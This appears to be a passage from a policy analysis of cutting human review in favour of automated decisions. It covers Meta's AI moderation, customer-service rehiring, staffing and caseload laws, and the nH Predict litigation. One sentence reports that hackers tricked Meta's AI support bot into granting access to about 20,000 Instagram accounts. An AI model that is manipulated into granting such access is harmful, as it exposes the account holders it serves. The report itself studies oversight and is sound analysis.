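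In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change was going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. They also said that users now had more trouble getting mistakes corrected, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

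Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations, and that users can appeal. The employees know the work firsthand, but they see only part of it and spoke after mass layoffs. Meta has figures for all of the work, but it also has an interest in presenting them favorably.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 90 percent of decisions are in languages where AI makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than people, and 10 percent in languages where it makes 50 percent more. If people made mistakes equally often in all of them, AI's mistakes as a share of theirs would be

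0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.50 = 0.87,

or 13 percent fewer on average. Employees who work on the second group of languages would still be right that moderation had become much worse there.

The average also doesn't show how many mistakes are later corrected. Suppose human reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts and appeals restored half, leaving 50 down. If AI wrongly removes 87 and smaller teams restore only a quarter of them, about 65 stay down, 30 percent more than before.

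One outside count seems to support the employees. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can count only the cases it hears of, and it may hear of more as it becomes better known. Some of the accounts may have broken the rules, and the count begins two months before Meta's announcement.

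A recent security failure shows more clearly how an automated error can spread. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Human support agents can fall for the same trick, but the hackers would have had to deceive many of them, and some would probably have raised the alarm.

To settle the dispute, independent reviewers would have to judge a random sample of decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. They would need to know the language and local politics of each post, and to report error rates by language. They should also measure how many wrongly removed posts Meta restores, and how quickly. If lasting errors had fallen in nearly every language, the employees' examples would be real but unrepresentative, whereas a rise in many languages, or for political posts in particular, would mean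 there was harm that Meta's average doesn't show.

Because Meta is introducing the systems gradually, it could also use difference-in-differences, with the kinds of content it has not yet switched as the comparison group. Even if AI alone does better than hurried contractors, that doesn't show it is better than AI supported by a well-staffed team.

Moderation can harm the moderators, which gives Meta another reason to remove human reviewers that the earlier model leaves out. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that moderators continually see the worst material online and are traumatized by it. This is a strong reason to let software handle graphic violence, but it has little bearing on who should decide whether a political post in a minority language breaks the rules.

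### Two companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

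In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank admitted that the jobs were not redundant, apologized to the employees and offered to let them stay.

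Neither company had removed human review in the strict sense, because these employees answered customers rather than checking a machine's decisions. The complaints also came from different people. At Klarna, the problem was the quality of service to customers. At the bank, the employees' union objected, and the bank was already paying overtime because of the mistake.

Such reversals may be common. Puri (2026), in *Companies Replaced Workers With AI*, cites industry data, first reported by ZDNET, in which 75 percent of organizations that had replaced employees with AI found that it cost more than it saved. Those organizations have a reason to bring people back even if nobody outside complains. The data don't measure how many have done so, or how often the AI's errors harmed anyone.

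### Who bears the errors and how quickly people return

| Case | Pressure to cut | Work taken from people | Who bore the errors | Time until the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government savings target | Checking evidence before raising a debt | Current and former welfare recipients | Over 4 years, almost 3 of them after the errors became public |
| MiDAS | Unclear; stricter rules and reported staff cuts | Deciding who had committed fraud | Unemployed people | 22 months |
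| Meta | Spending on AI, layoffs | Much of content review | Users | No reversal so far |
| Klarna | Lower service costs | Most customer service chats | Customers | About 15 months, partial |
| Commonwealth Bank | Lower service costs | 45 call-handling jobs | Callers and remaining staff | About a month |

Robodebt matches the healthcare pattern most fully. A demand for savings led an organization to remove staff, and people who had little power to object suffered for years. The commission could document why the department removed its officers, which the healthcare studies establish less well. Unlike those studies, however, it had no comparable group of recipients whose cases officers still reviewed. The MiDAS case also involved staff removal and harm, but there is less evidence that cost was the reason. At Meta, the cost pressure and staff cuts are fairly clear, but the harm is disputed.

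The cases also fit the idea that organizations bring people back quickly when errors affect paying customers, and slowly when the victims can't leave. An unemployed person in Michigan had no other unemployment agency, while a Klarna customer could pay another way. Meta's users are in between, because they can leave but would lose their contacts and audience, and advertisers provide most of the company's revenue.

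Five cases can't establish this, and some of the details count against it. Klarna took 15 months and Michigan took 22, which is not a big difference. Commonwealth Bank, the fastest, responded to a union. Members of US Medicare Advantage plans can change insurer every year, yet UnitedHealthcare's denials of nursing-home care rose for three years in a row. The two slowest organizations were the two public agencies, so the cause could be something else about government, such as ministers' reluctance to admit a mistake.

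A better explanation may be whether an error costs the organization money or makes it money. Commonwealth Bank had to pay overtime almost immediately after cutting too many staff. But when someone paid a false debt generated by Robodebt, the government gained until a court case forced it to return the money. In that case, as with insurers' wrongful denials, the deployer gains from the error at first. Its share of the harm is then negative, so the earlier model understates how long it will tolerate errors. This would also explain why UnitedHealthcare's denials rose even though its members could leave.

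### Why most known cases are failures

Journalists, courts and royal commissions investigate disasters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 organizations remove human review and it goes badly at 50 of them. If outsiders write about 25 of those failures and only 2 of the other 950 cases, a reader would conclude that removal fails more than 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent. Some failures also go unnoticed, as Michigan's would have if the state had looked only at appeals. We therefore can't estimate from the known cases how often removal does harm. The breast-screening trials avoid this problem because the researchers committed to measuring the result before they knew what it would be.

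The same bias affects how long reversals seem to take. If a public agency removes its reviewers, notices the errors within a month and puts the people back, the episode may never appear in the news. Robodebt became famous partly because it went on for so long. Small companies that quietly rehire are also missing from the known cases, while Klarna drew attention when it reversed its decision because it had publicized its AI assistant. To find out whether public agencies are slower to reverse such removals, researchers would need a list of organizations made at the time each one removed its reviewers, before anyone knew which removals would fail.

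## Rules that fix the number or the qualification of people

The law often sets how many staff hospitals, laboratories and airlines must have, but no law told the Australian welfare department how many compliance officers to keep, or Meta how many moderators. Some of these staffing rules have lasted for decades, although employers would save money without them, while others ended before anyone had to comply. A newer kind of rule instead requires a qualified person to make the decision or to be able to overrule the machine.

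### Queensland's nurse ratios

In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum numbers of nurses for acute medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. A ward must average one nurse for every four patients in the morning and afternoon, and one for every seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, *RN4CAST Australia*, 2021). A ward with 28 patients needs seven nurses by day and four at night.

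In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule did not cover. They used the records of about 232,000 patients from the year before the rule and 257,000 from 2018, and surveyed nurses about their workloads. QUT, where some of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs*, that nurses at the covered hospitals ended up with nearly one patient fewer on average, while workloads at the comparison hospitals stayed the same.

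The table shows how the odds of death and readmission changed, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change from before the rule to 2018 | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | −11% (−16 to −5) | +7% (−3 to +17) | −17% (−26 to −7) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 0% (−5 to +4) | +6% (+1 to +12) | −6% (−12 to +1) |

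The last column compares the changes in the two groups directly, because a significant fall in one and no significant change in the other do not prove that the changes differ. The comparison is a rough calculation from the published intervals and treats the groups as independent. On this calculation, chance is unlikely to explain the difference in deaths but could explain the difference in readmissions. Part of the difference in deaths comes from an apparent rise at the comparison hospitals. If that rise was not real, the effect is closer to 11 percent than to 17.

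McHugh and colleagues also estimated that, for each patient taken off a nurse's load, the odds of death fell by 7 percent (with a range from 1 to 14 percent) and the odds of readmission by 7 percent. Since the covered hospitals cut the load by nearly one patient per nurse, staffing would explain roughly 40 to 60 percent of their improvement in deaths. Chance or other changes at those hospitals would have to explain the rest.

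The study has only one measurement from before the rule, so it can't show whether the two groups were already diverging. Patients at the covered hospitals were also sicker at the start, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Greater nurse staffing may improve patient outcomes and reduce costs*. Only about three in ten nurses answered the surveys, and 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for a reliable measure of staffing. However, the study's findings are consistent with English data. In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, which covers 626,313 admissions, each day of below-average registered-nurse staffing early in a stay was associated with an 8 percent higher risk of death.

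It seems to have become easier for nurses to notice problems in time, the part of their work closest to human review. Before the rule, nearly one in three nurses told Aiken and colleagues that their ward had too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. When a hospital's load fell by one patient per nurse, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to detect such changes fell by 13 percent.

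The researchers estimate that the 27 hospitals avoided 145 deaths and 29,222 days of hospital care. They put the savings at about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. But a hospital has to pay its nurses in cash, and an empty bed saves much less unless the hospital closes it or avoids opening another. Even with no savings, the extra nurses cost at most about A$240,000 for each death avoided.

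Hospitals report that they have followed the rule closely. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 120* (2019), the health minister reported that 27 of 14,375 shifts fell short in September 2018. Nine of those were at one hospital, where each shortfall lasted less than two hours. Nurses at the covered hospitals reported an average of 4.37 patients each, slightly above the daytime ratio. They may have counted differently from the hospitals, since the rule applies to the average for a ward.

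The ratios remain in force under a 2023 regulation, according to Queensland Health's *Planned surgery*. The state extended them to more mental health wards in 2019 and publishes compliance rates, as Queensland Health's *Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service* shows. The ratios stayed in place after the government changed in 2024, and the new health minister confirmed in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 511* (2026) that the requirement applies to each ward on each shift.

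### The US floor for nursing homes

The United States adopted a national minimum staffing rule for nursing homes in May 2024, but it ended before the first hiring deadline. Each home would have had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nursing assistants, and keep a registered nurse on site at all hours. A home with 100 residents would have needed to fill about 44 eight-hour nursing shifts a day.

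Homes outside rural areas had until May 2026 to meet the total and provide a registered nurse around the clock, and rural homes had until May 2027. The separate minimums for registered nurses and assistants would have followed between 2027 and 2029. The repeal notice in the Federal Register describes how the rule ended:

- In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the main requirements, in a case brought by the nursing homes' trade association. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A court in Iowa also struck them down in June.
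- In July 2025 Congress barred CMS, the Medicare agency, from enforcing the standards until September 30, 2034. The ban was part of a large budget law.
- In December 2025 CMS repealed the standards, with effect from February 2026. When the ban expires, there will be no standard to enforce unless the government writes a new one.

Nursing homes must again meet the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and "sufficient" staff at other times. Inspectors can easily check the eight hours, but they have to argue about whether staffing at other times is sufficient.

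The industry argued that homes could not find enough nurses. One forecast in the repeal notice puts the 2037 shortage of registered nurses at 13 percent outside metropolitan areas and 5 percent within them. Rural and tribal homes warned that they might close even with the available exemptions, which could force residents to move far from their families and communities. A home that can't hire enough nurses can also meet a staffing minimum by admitting fewer people, which doesn't help the people it turns away.

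The forecasts of closures remain untested because the rule never applied, but California offers some evidence on hiring. In 2018 it raised its own minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day, slightly above the later federal figure, and set a minimum of 2.4 hours for nursing assistants. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California's homes with those in neighboring states and found that total nursing time rose by 4.8 percent, or about 11 minutes. About 90 percent of homes met the new total, but only 70 percent met the minimum for assistants.

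CMS estimated that the repeal would save $5.5 billion a year, or about $370,000 for the average home. This is probably too high because it generally leaves out the exemptions that some homes would have received. As a cost of the repeal, CMS counted $326 million a year in extra Medicare spending. It left out similar costs to other payers and put no value on residents' health, so its comparison covered the savings much more fully than the possible harm.

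Governments would have paid much of the bill if homes had passed their costs on. CMS expected that Medicaid would then pay 67 percent of those costs and Medicare 11 percent. The rule did not raise either program's rates, so homes faced a definite expense without knowing whether they would be reimbursed. Congress could also reduce expected federal spending by suspending the rule.

Two less demanding parts of the 2024 rule survived the repeal. Homes must still assess their residents' needs and staff accordingly, though they largely judge for themselves what staffing that requires. States must report how much of their Medicaid payments to these homes goes to the pay of care workers and support staff, but this doesn't require anyone to hire.

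### A daily limit for people who screen smears

A nurse ratio gives nurses more time for each patient but does not set a time for any task. The US rule for cervical smears comes closer to doing so. A screener examines a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, so finding the few abnormal ones requires close attention. In the 1980s, journalists reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, which rewarded rushing. Congress responded by passing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

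Under the rules that followed, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even by working at two laboratories. The 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or an average of 4.8 minutes each. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) adds that a supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassesses it every six months. Laboratories must not treat 100 as a target, and they must reexamine at least 10 percent of the slides each screener called normal, which gives the supervisor some evidence of what the screener misses.

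Regulators then had to decide how to count slides that a machine had partly examined. Some devices select areas of a slide for a person to look at. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the devices, counts such a slide as half, or 2.4 minutes, according to its presentation to a federal advisory committee (FDA (2016)). If the screener sees something suspicious and examines the whole slide, it counts as one and a half, or 7.2 minutes. Someone who looks at 160 slides and examines 20 of them in full has reached the limit:

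140 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 100.

This method gives screeners extra time when they find something suspicious. If every machine-assisted slide counted the same, whether or not it was fully examined, a laboratory could process more slides by discouraging full examinations.

The FDA went further in 1998, when it approved a system that could clear up to a quarter of slides without anyone looking at them. The 100-slide limit still applied to slides that people examined in full, so the machine could take over part of the work without cutting the time for the rest.

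The limit covered the whole country, so there were no comparable US laboratories without it, and evidence on outcomes is limited. In MAVARIC, a British randomized trial that Kitchener and colleagues reported in 2011, machine-assisted reading was 8 percent less sensitive to serious precancers than full manual reading. That result concerns the older devices and doesn't show whether 100 is the right limit for people.

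Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any limit below the current one would be an improvement, but that changing the number alone would not be enough. Roberson (2012) pointed out that the limit dates from before automated screening, and asked regulators to leave room for new technology and to account for breaks and data entry. In August 2026, New York State proposed reducing its limit to 80 slides, or six minutes per slide. The formula from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, would count only hours spent examining slides, so a screener who spent six hours doing so could examine 60.

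Laboratories do not always comply. In 2024, inspectors cited one that had no records of the workload limits for any of its three screeners. But inspectors can check compliance with the rule by comparing slide counts with hours worked.

A limit like this could make a requirement for human review more effective. In the earlier model, a $3 penalty for having no reviewer led the indebted owner to pay for a quick sign-off at $0.40 instead of a full review at $4. Suppose the law also capped cases per reviewer, so that the owner had to pay for $4 of a reviewer's time on every case. Including the owner's share of the harm, each decision would then cost the owner $7.07 with full review, $9.14 with no reviewer, and $9.84 with a careless sign-off. The owner would choose full review because rushing reviewers would no longer save money. Without the penalty, however, having no reviewer would cost only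 $6.14, so the owner would choose that and the cap would have no effect.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in most aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long flights often carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours at a time during the cruise while the other sleeps. An airline that now sends three pilots on a route could then send two.

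The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as current practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be. They drew on simulator experiments, interviews, a survey and earlier research.

One problem is noticing that the pilot has fallen ill. In one simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors can track a pilot's eyes or heart rate, but they are less reliable than a colleague, especially if the pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague may notice sweating or an odd decision and can ask about it.

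A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one experiment, the pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through it together. Waking the second pilot is not an immediate remedy, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Under the experimental procedure, pilots were instructed not to help with decisions for 15 minutes after waking, but most found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong.

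Changing the two-pilot rule may save little unless regulators also allow longer duty periods. Rutten and colleagues assumed that Europe's limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, and on that assumption they did not expect an economic benefit. Airlines and manufacturers would still have to pay for new cockpit systems, procedures and training.

These findings do not prove that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they planned, one experiment had few participants, and no large airliners with a single pilot exist for comparison. The rule held because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to remove a person. EASA decided it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend a change, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

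Pilots' unions had also campaigned against the change. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links the pause to their opposition, and FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the findings. But the unions were not the only obstacle, since EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first.

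The rule also does more to secure a pilot's time than a similar rule would for a claims clerk. An airline can't shorten a flight to save the second pilot's time or assign that pilot to ten flights at once, but an insurer can easily give one clerk ten times as many files.

### Laws that require a qualified person

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on January 1, 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. California already required a qualified professional for such denials, so the law mainly changes how insurers may use software.

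The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by saying that its program only matches codes. The software must also take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data. This requirement addresses forecasts like naviHealth's, although federal law largely prevents states from regulating the Medicare Advantage plans that used them.

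SB 1120 requires a qualified reviewer but sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. Reviews as fast as those reported at Cigna would still appear to violate the law, and state regulators can inspect the software and fine insurers. But to prove that a doctor hadn't read a file, regulators would probably need records of how long it was open. The Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months averaged nearly 2,900 per working day. A caseload limit like the one for smears would have made that illegal, and regulators would not have had to show what the doctor was thinking.

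Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in decisions about credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duty to provide support might be read to include enough time, but neither article limits how many cases a person may handle.

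Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control, where a wrong match can be especially harmful. Two people who trust the machine may also confirm the same mistake, particularly if each has only a few seconds.

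These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Pressure to relieve businesses of the rule came before its first deadline, as it did with the nursing-home floor.

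It is not yet clear how either law affects people. Researchers could use random samples of files to compare wrongful denials in California with those in states without such a law.

### Why some rules held

| Rule | Still in force? | Do organizations follow it? | Better outcomes? | Does it secure time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland's ratios | Yes, since 2016 | Nearly always, by hospitals' own reports | Probably fewer deaths | Indirectly, through smaller workloads |
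| US nursing-home floor | No, repealed before the first hiring deadline | Never applied | Untested | It would have set total nursing hours |
| Smear limits | Yes | Inspectors check and find some violations | No good comparison | Yes, 4.8 minutes per slide on average |
| Two-pilot rule | Yes | Easy to check | No direct comparison; supported by simulator findings | Yes, apart from short breaks |
| SB 1120 | Yes, since 2025 | Hard to see from outside | Untested | No |
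| Article 14 | Postponement proposed before it was due to apply | Too early to judge | Untested | No |

The rules that held all govern things an outsider can count, such as nurses on a ward, slides in a day or pilots in a cockpit. This makes them easier to enforce but doesn't guarantee survival or compliance. The US floor was just as countable and didn't survive. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63 percent of larger hospitals met that standard in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

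Money seems to matter a great deal. Queensland's government runs the hospitals to which its ratios apply, so it paid for the extra nurses itself. US nursing homes are mostly private businesses that depend on fixed government rates. South Korea later gave some hospitals public funds to improve nurses' working conditions. In *Effect of Nurses' Working Conditions Improvement Policy on Patient Outcomes*, staffing grades rose at the 60 hospitals that received the money and did not change at 39 comparison hospitals. The funded hospitals were more often large or in the capital region, where hiring may be easier, so the money may not explain all of the difference.

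An organized profession can also defend a rule. QNMU's *Ratios Save Lives and Money* describes a campaign by Queensland's nurses' union that began in 2015 and continues. Pilots have strong unions too. Such groups have an interest in keeping jobs, which is a reason to check their safety claims. But they notice violations from the inside and keep pressing after the public has lost interest. Claims reviewers and content moderators who work for outside contractors have much less power to defend a rule.

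A rule is easiest to repeal before it takes effect. When CMS repealed the nursing-home staffing minimum without first taking public comment, one reason it gave was that nobody yet relied on the rule. Once a hospital has hired the nurses a rule requires, patients and staff have something to lose from repeal, and researchers can measure what the rule achieved. Long phase-in periods give employers time to recruit, but they also give opponents time to overturn the rule in court or in Congress.

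These explanations come from a few rules that differ in many ways. Queensland had public hospitals, a determined union and published compliance figures, so its experience can't show which mattered most.

### When the technology improves

A rule that prevents organizations from cutting human oversight to save money may also prevent them from reducing it for good reasons. If a law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, Swedish clinics could not have used the results of the MASAI trial to cut reading work by 44 percent, and patients elsewhere would have kept waiting for the radiologists' time. A rule that fixes the number of reviewers would also make a deployer keep paying for them after the system had become accurate enough not to need them.

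Aviation crew rules have changed before. Many airliners once had a flight engineer as a third crew member in the cockpit. In 1981, after automation had taken over much of the engineer's work, a US presidential task force concluded that new aircraft could fly safely with a crew of two. EASA applies a similar standard today, allowing one pilot to replace two only if the result is at least as safe. Such a standard leaves room for better technology, but the regulator needs access to the system, enough expertise to judge it, and the willingness to refuse when manufacturers don't provide the evidence.

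The choice of what to count also affects whether a rule still works when the workload changes. Suppose a law required the invented insurer to employ two reviewers. It would have to keep both even if better software halved the number of proposed refusals, and it could still overload them if claims doubled. Under a limit of 50 files per reviewer per day, the insurer would need two reviewers for 100 proposed refusals a day, one for 50 and four for 200. But it could then save on reviewers by setting the software to propose fewer refusals, which would benefit its customers, or by labelling some refusals as something else. A regulator would have to define a refusal broadly enough to include a claim that the insurer never answers.

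## Lawsuits, public ratings and investigations as restraints on cost-cutting

A caseload limit sets how many reviewers an insurer must employ. Lawsuits, public ratings and investigations leave that decision to the insurer but can penalize or expose a bad one. They don't become outdated when software improves, since an insurer with an accurate system makes few errors that could be penalized or exposed. But they restrain cost-cutting only if the consequences reach the people who decide on the cuts soon enough to affect their decisions.

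### How nursing homes keep assets from injured residents

Many US nursing homes consist of several companies. An operating company holds the license and employs the nurses, a property company owns the building and charges rent, and a management company runs the home for a fee. The same people may own all three.

Suppose the operating company has $300,000 in the bank after paying wages, rent and fees, and a court awards an injured resident $2 million. The company's liability insurance pays $1 million and the company pays its $300,000, so the resident is still owed $700,000, even though the sister company's building is worth $15 million. The owners lose $300,000, or 15 percent of the award, plus whatever the insurer adds to later premiums.

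The resident can also sue the management company, and may win if that company set the staffing budget that led to the injury. To collect from the value of the building, which a separate company owns, the resident must usually persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies, which courts are reluctant to do. Rent and fees paid to related companies also make a home look poorer than it is. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, estimated that nursing homes in Illinois hid 63 percent of their 2019 profits by inflating such payments.

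Debt also protects owners. *Healthcare Provider Bankruptcies* (Antill, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping assets from malpractice claimants among the reasons healthcare firms borrow heavily. If the $15 million building carries a $14 million mortgage, a claimant who somehow reached it could collect only $1 million after the lender was paid.

### What bankruptcy does to claimants and residents

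A US company that can't pay its debts can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and keep running while it renegotiates them. The filing halts most lawsuits against it. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, and people injured before the filing generally wait with suppliers and other creditors to share what remains. Antill and colleagues put the usual wait at one to two years. If $1 million remains for $5 million of such claims, each creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a resident with an uninsured $2 million award would get $400,000.

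Genesis HealthCare, one of the largest US nursing-home chains, filed for bankruptcy in July 2025. Earlier lawsuits had accused it of "grossly substandard nursing care", according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group critical of private equity.

Bankruptcy also harms a nursing home's remaining residents. Antill and colleagues compared bankrupt nursing homes with similar homes that never filed, using payroll records from late 2016 to early 2020. Total staffing hardly changed, but the number of workers leaving each week rose by 10 percent of its average. The homes replaced almost all of them, paid higher wages and used more contract workers, so the researchers think experienced staff were quitting rather than being laid off to cut costs.

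The study estimated the effect of bankruptcy on patients using each patient's distance from bankrupt and other homes, much as Gupta and colleagues did for private equity. Care in a recently bankrupt home raised the chance of hospitalization by 1.44 percentage points, or about 4 percent of the average. Use of physical restraints rose by 77 percent and bedsores by 14 percent. In a survey experiment, 247 current and former nursing-home workers read about the same patients in the care of a nurse who had worked at the home for either a year or a week. They predicted bad outcomes 44 percent more often when the nurse was new. This supports the explanation that staff turnover caused the harm, although the survey measured workers' expectations, not patients' actual outcomes.

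Adrienne Sabety, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg Government that these injuries may lead to further claims (*Nursing Homes Shrouded by Regulatory Changes, Financial Strain*). The injuries also limit how far courts can use damages to discipline a home, because an award large enough to bankrupt it may compensate one resident at the expense of others. Antill and colleagues suggest limiting how much healthcare firms can borrow, as regulators do with banks. This resembles Shavell's minimum asset requirement and would leave more money for claimants while making bankruptcy less likely.

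### Whether lawsuits have changed staffing

Lawsuits can encourage nursing homes to staff better only if well-run homes are sued less often. *Relationship between Quality of Care and Negligence Litigation in Nursing Homes* (Studdert, Spittal and colleagues, 2011) examined 4,716 claims against 1,465 homes from 1998 to 2006. Homes with more nursing-assistant hours were sued slightly less often. But homes with some of the best inspection records still had a 40 percent chance of being sued in a given year, compared with 47 percent for homes with some of the worst.

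If each claim cost $200,000, moving from the worst group to the best would save a home $14,000 a year. That is less than half of one nursing assistant's yearly pay at the 2019 wages Gandhi and colleagues used.

*Does Litigation Increase or Decrease Health Care Quality?* (Stevenson, Spittal and Studdert, 2013) found no improvement in nursing homes after lawsuits, and perhaps a slight decline. Money spent on lawyers and settlements may have left less for care. But every home in these studies faced the threat of a lawsuit, so they can't show how homes would behave if nobody could sue.

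Liability passes the first test, since residents can still sue. It does poorly on the second because owners can arrange their companies to avoid paying, and there is little evidence that it passes the third.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth can pay any likely award, so the case against it tests whether liability works better when the defendant has money. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). His estate and another patient's sued in November 2023, and more plaintiffs joined in April 2024. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict, which forecasts how long patients will need care, in place of doctors.

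Five of the plaintiffs' seven claims failed in February 2025 because federal law on Medicare Advantage overrides most state law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, survived because the court could decide them from the insurance documents. Those documents said that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

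Judge John Tunheim let patients' suit against UnitedHealth proceed even though none of the plaintiffs had completed the four levels of appeal normally required before suing. They alleged that patients who couldn't pay for care had grown worse or died while waiting. They also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that almost no case could reach a court. The judge had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky, where it argued in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that waiving the appeals requirement would be a reversible error.

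The surviving claims can only hold the insurer to what it promised. If a doctor signed every denial, the court may have to decide whether a signature based on the forecast counts as a doctor's decision or only as nominal review. An insurer that loses on this point might, if regulators allow it, reword its documents instead of improving its reviews.

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and its *Order* of March 2026 required the company to produce documents on:

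- its policies for claims for skilled nursing care, back to January 2017
- the design, purpose and use of nH Predict
- its purchase of naviHealth to manage such care, and the savings it expected
- performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend how much care to cover
- its internal AI Review Board, including the members' names

The company could withhold the program's source code and data, as well as the company's overall revenue and profits. It also did not have to produce policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. An employee had sworn that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates were highest at these hospitals, so on this evidence the program did not produce those denials.

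The documents could show how often doctors overruled the forecast, a figure the companies did not give in their public replies. But outsiders might not see them, because the court can keep some of the evidence sealed.

### Eight years from first use to a possible trial

UnitedHealth had until March 30, 2026 to hand over the documents. The court extended the deadline to April 29 after the company said it had to collect records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The court granted another extension in May. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

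Those dates may slip, since the court has moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October and invited proposals for the other dates, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026). The court also let UnitedHealth add a defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs want damages partly for premiums they say were too high for the service they got. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), their lawyers complained that UnitedHealth had known of this theory of damages since 2023. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiffs would have to rely on other damages, such as losses from the refused care.

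The court issued another schedule on September 18. That is the latest filing in Georgetown Law's list, which shows no request yet to certify a class. A separate case against Cigna over its PxDx system is on a similar timetable, and the plaintiffs' request to certify a class is due in October 2026, according to a *Minute Order* (2026).

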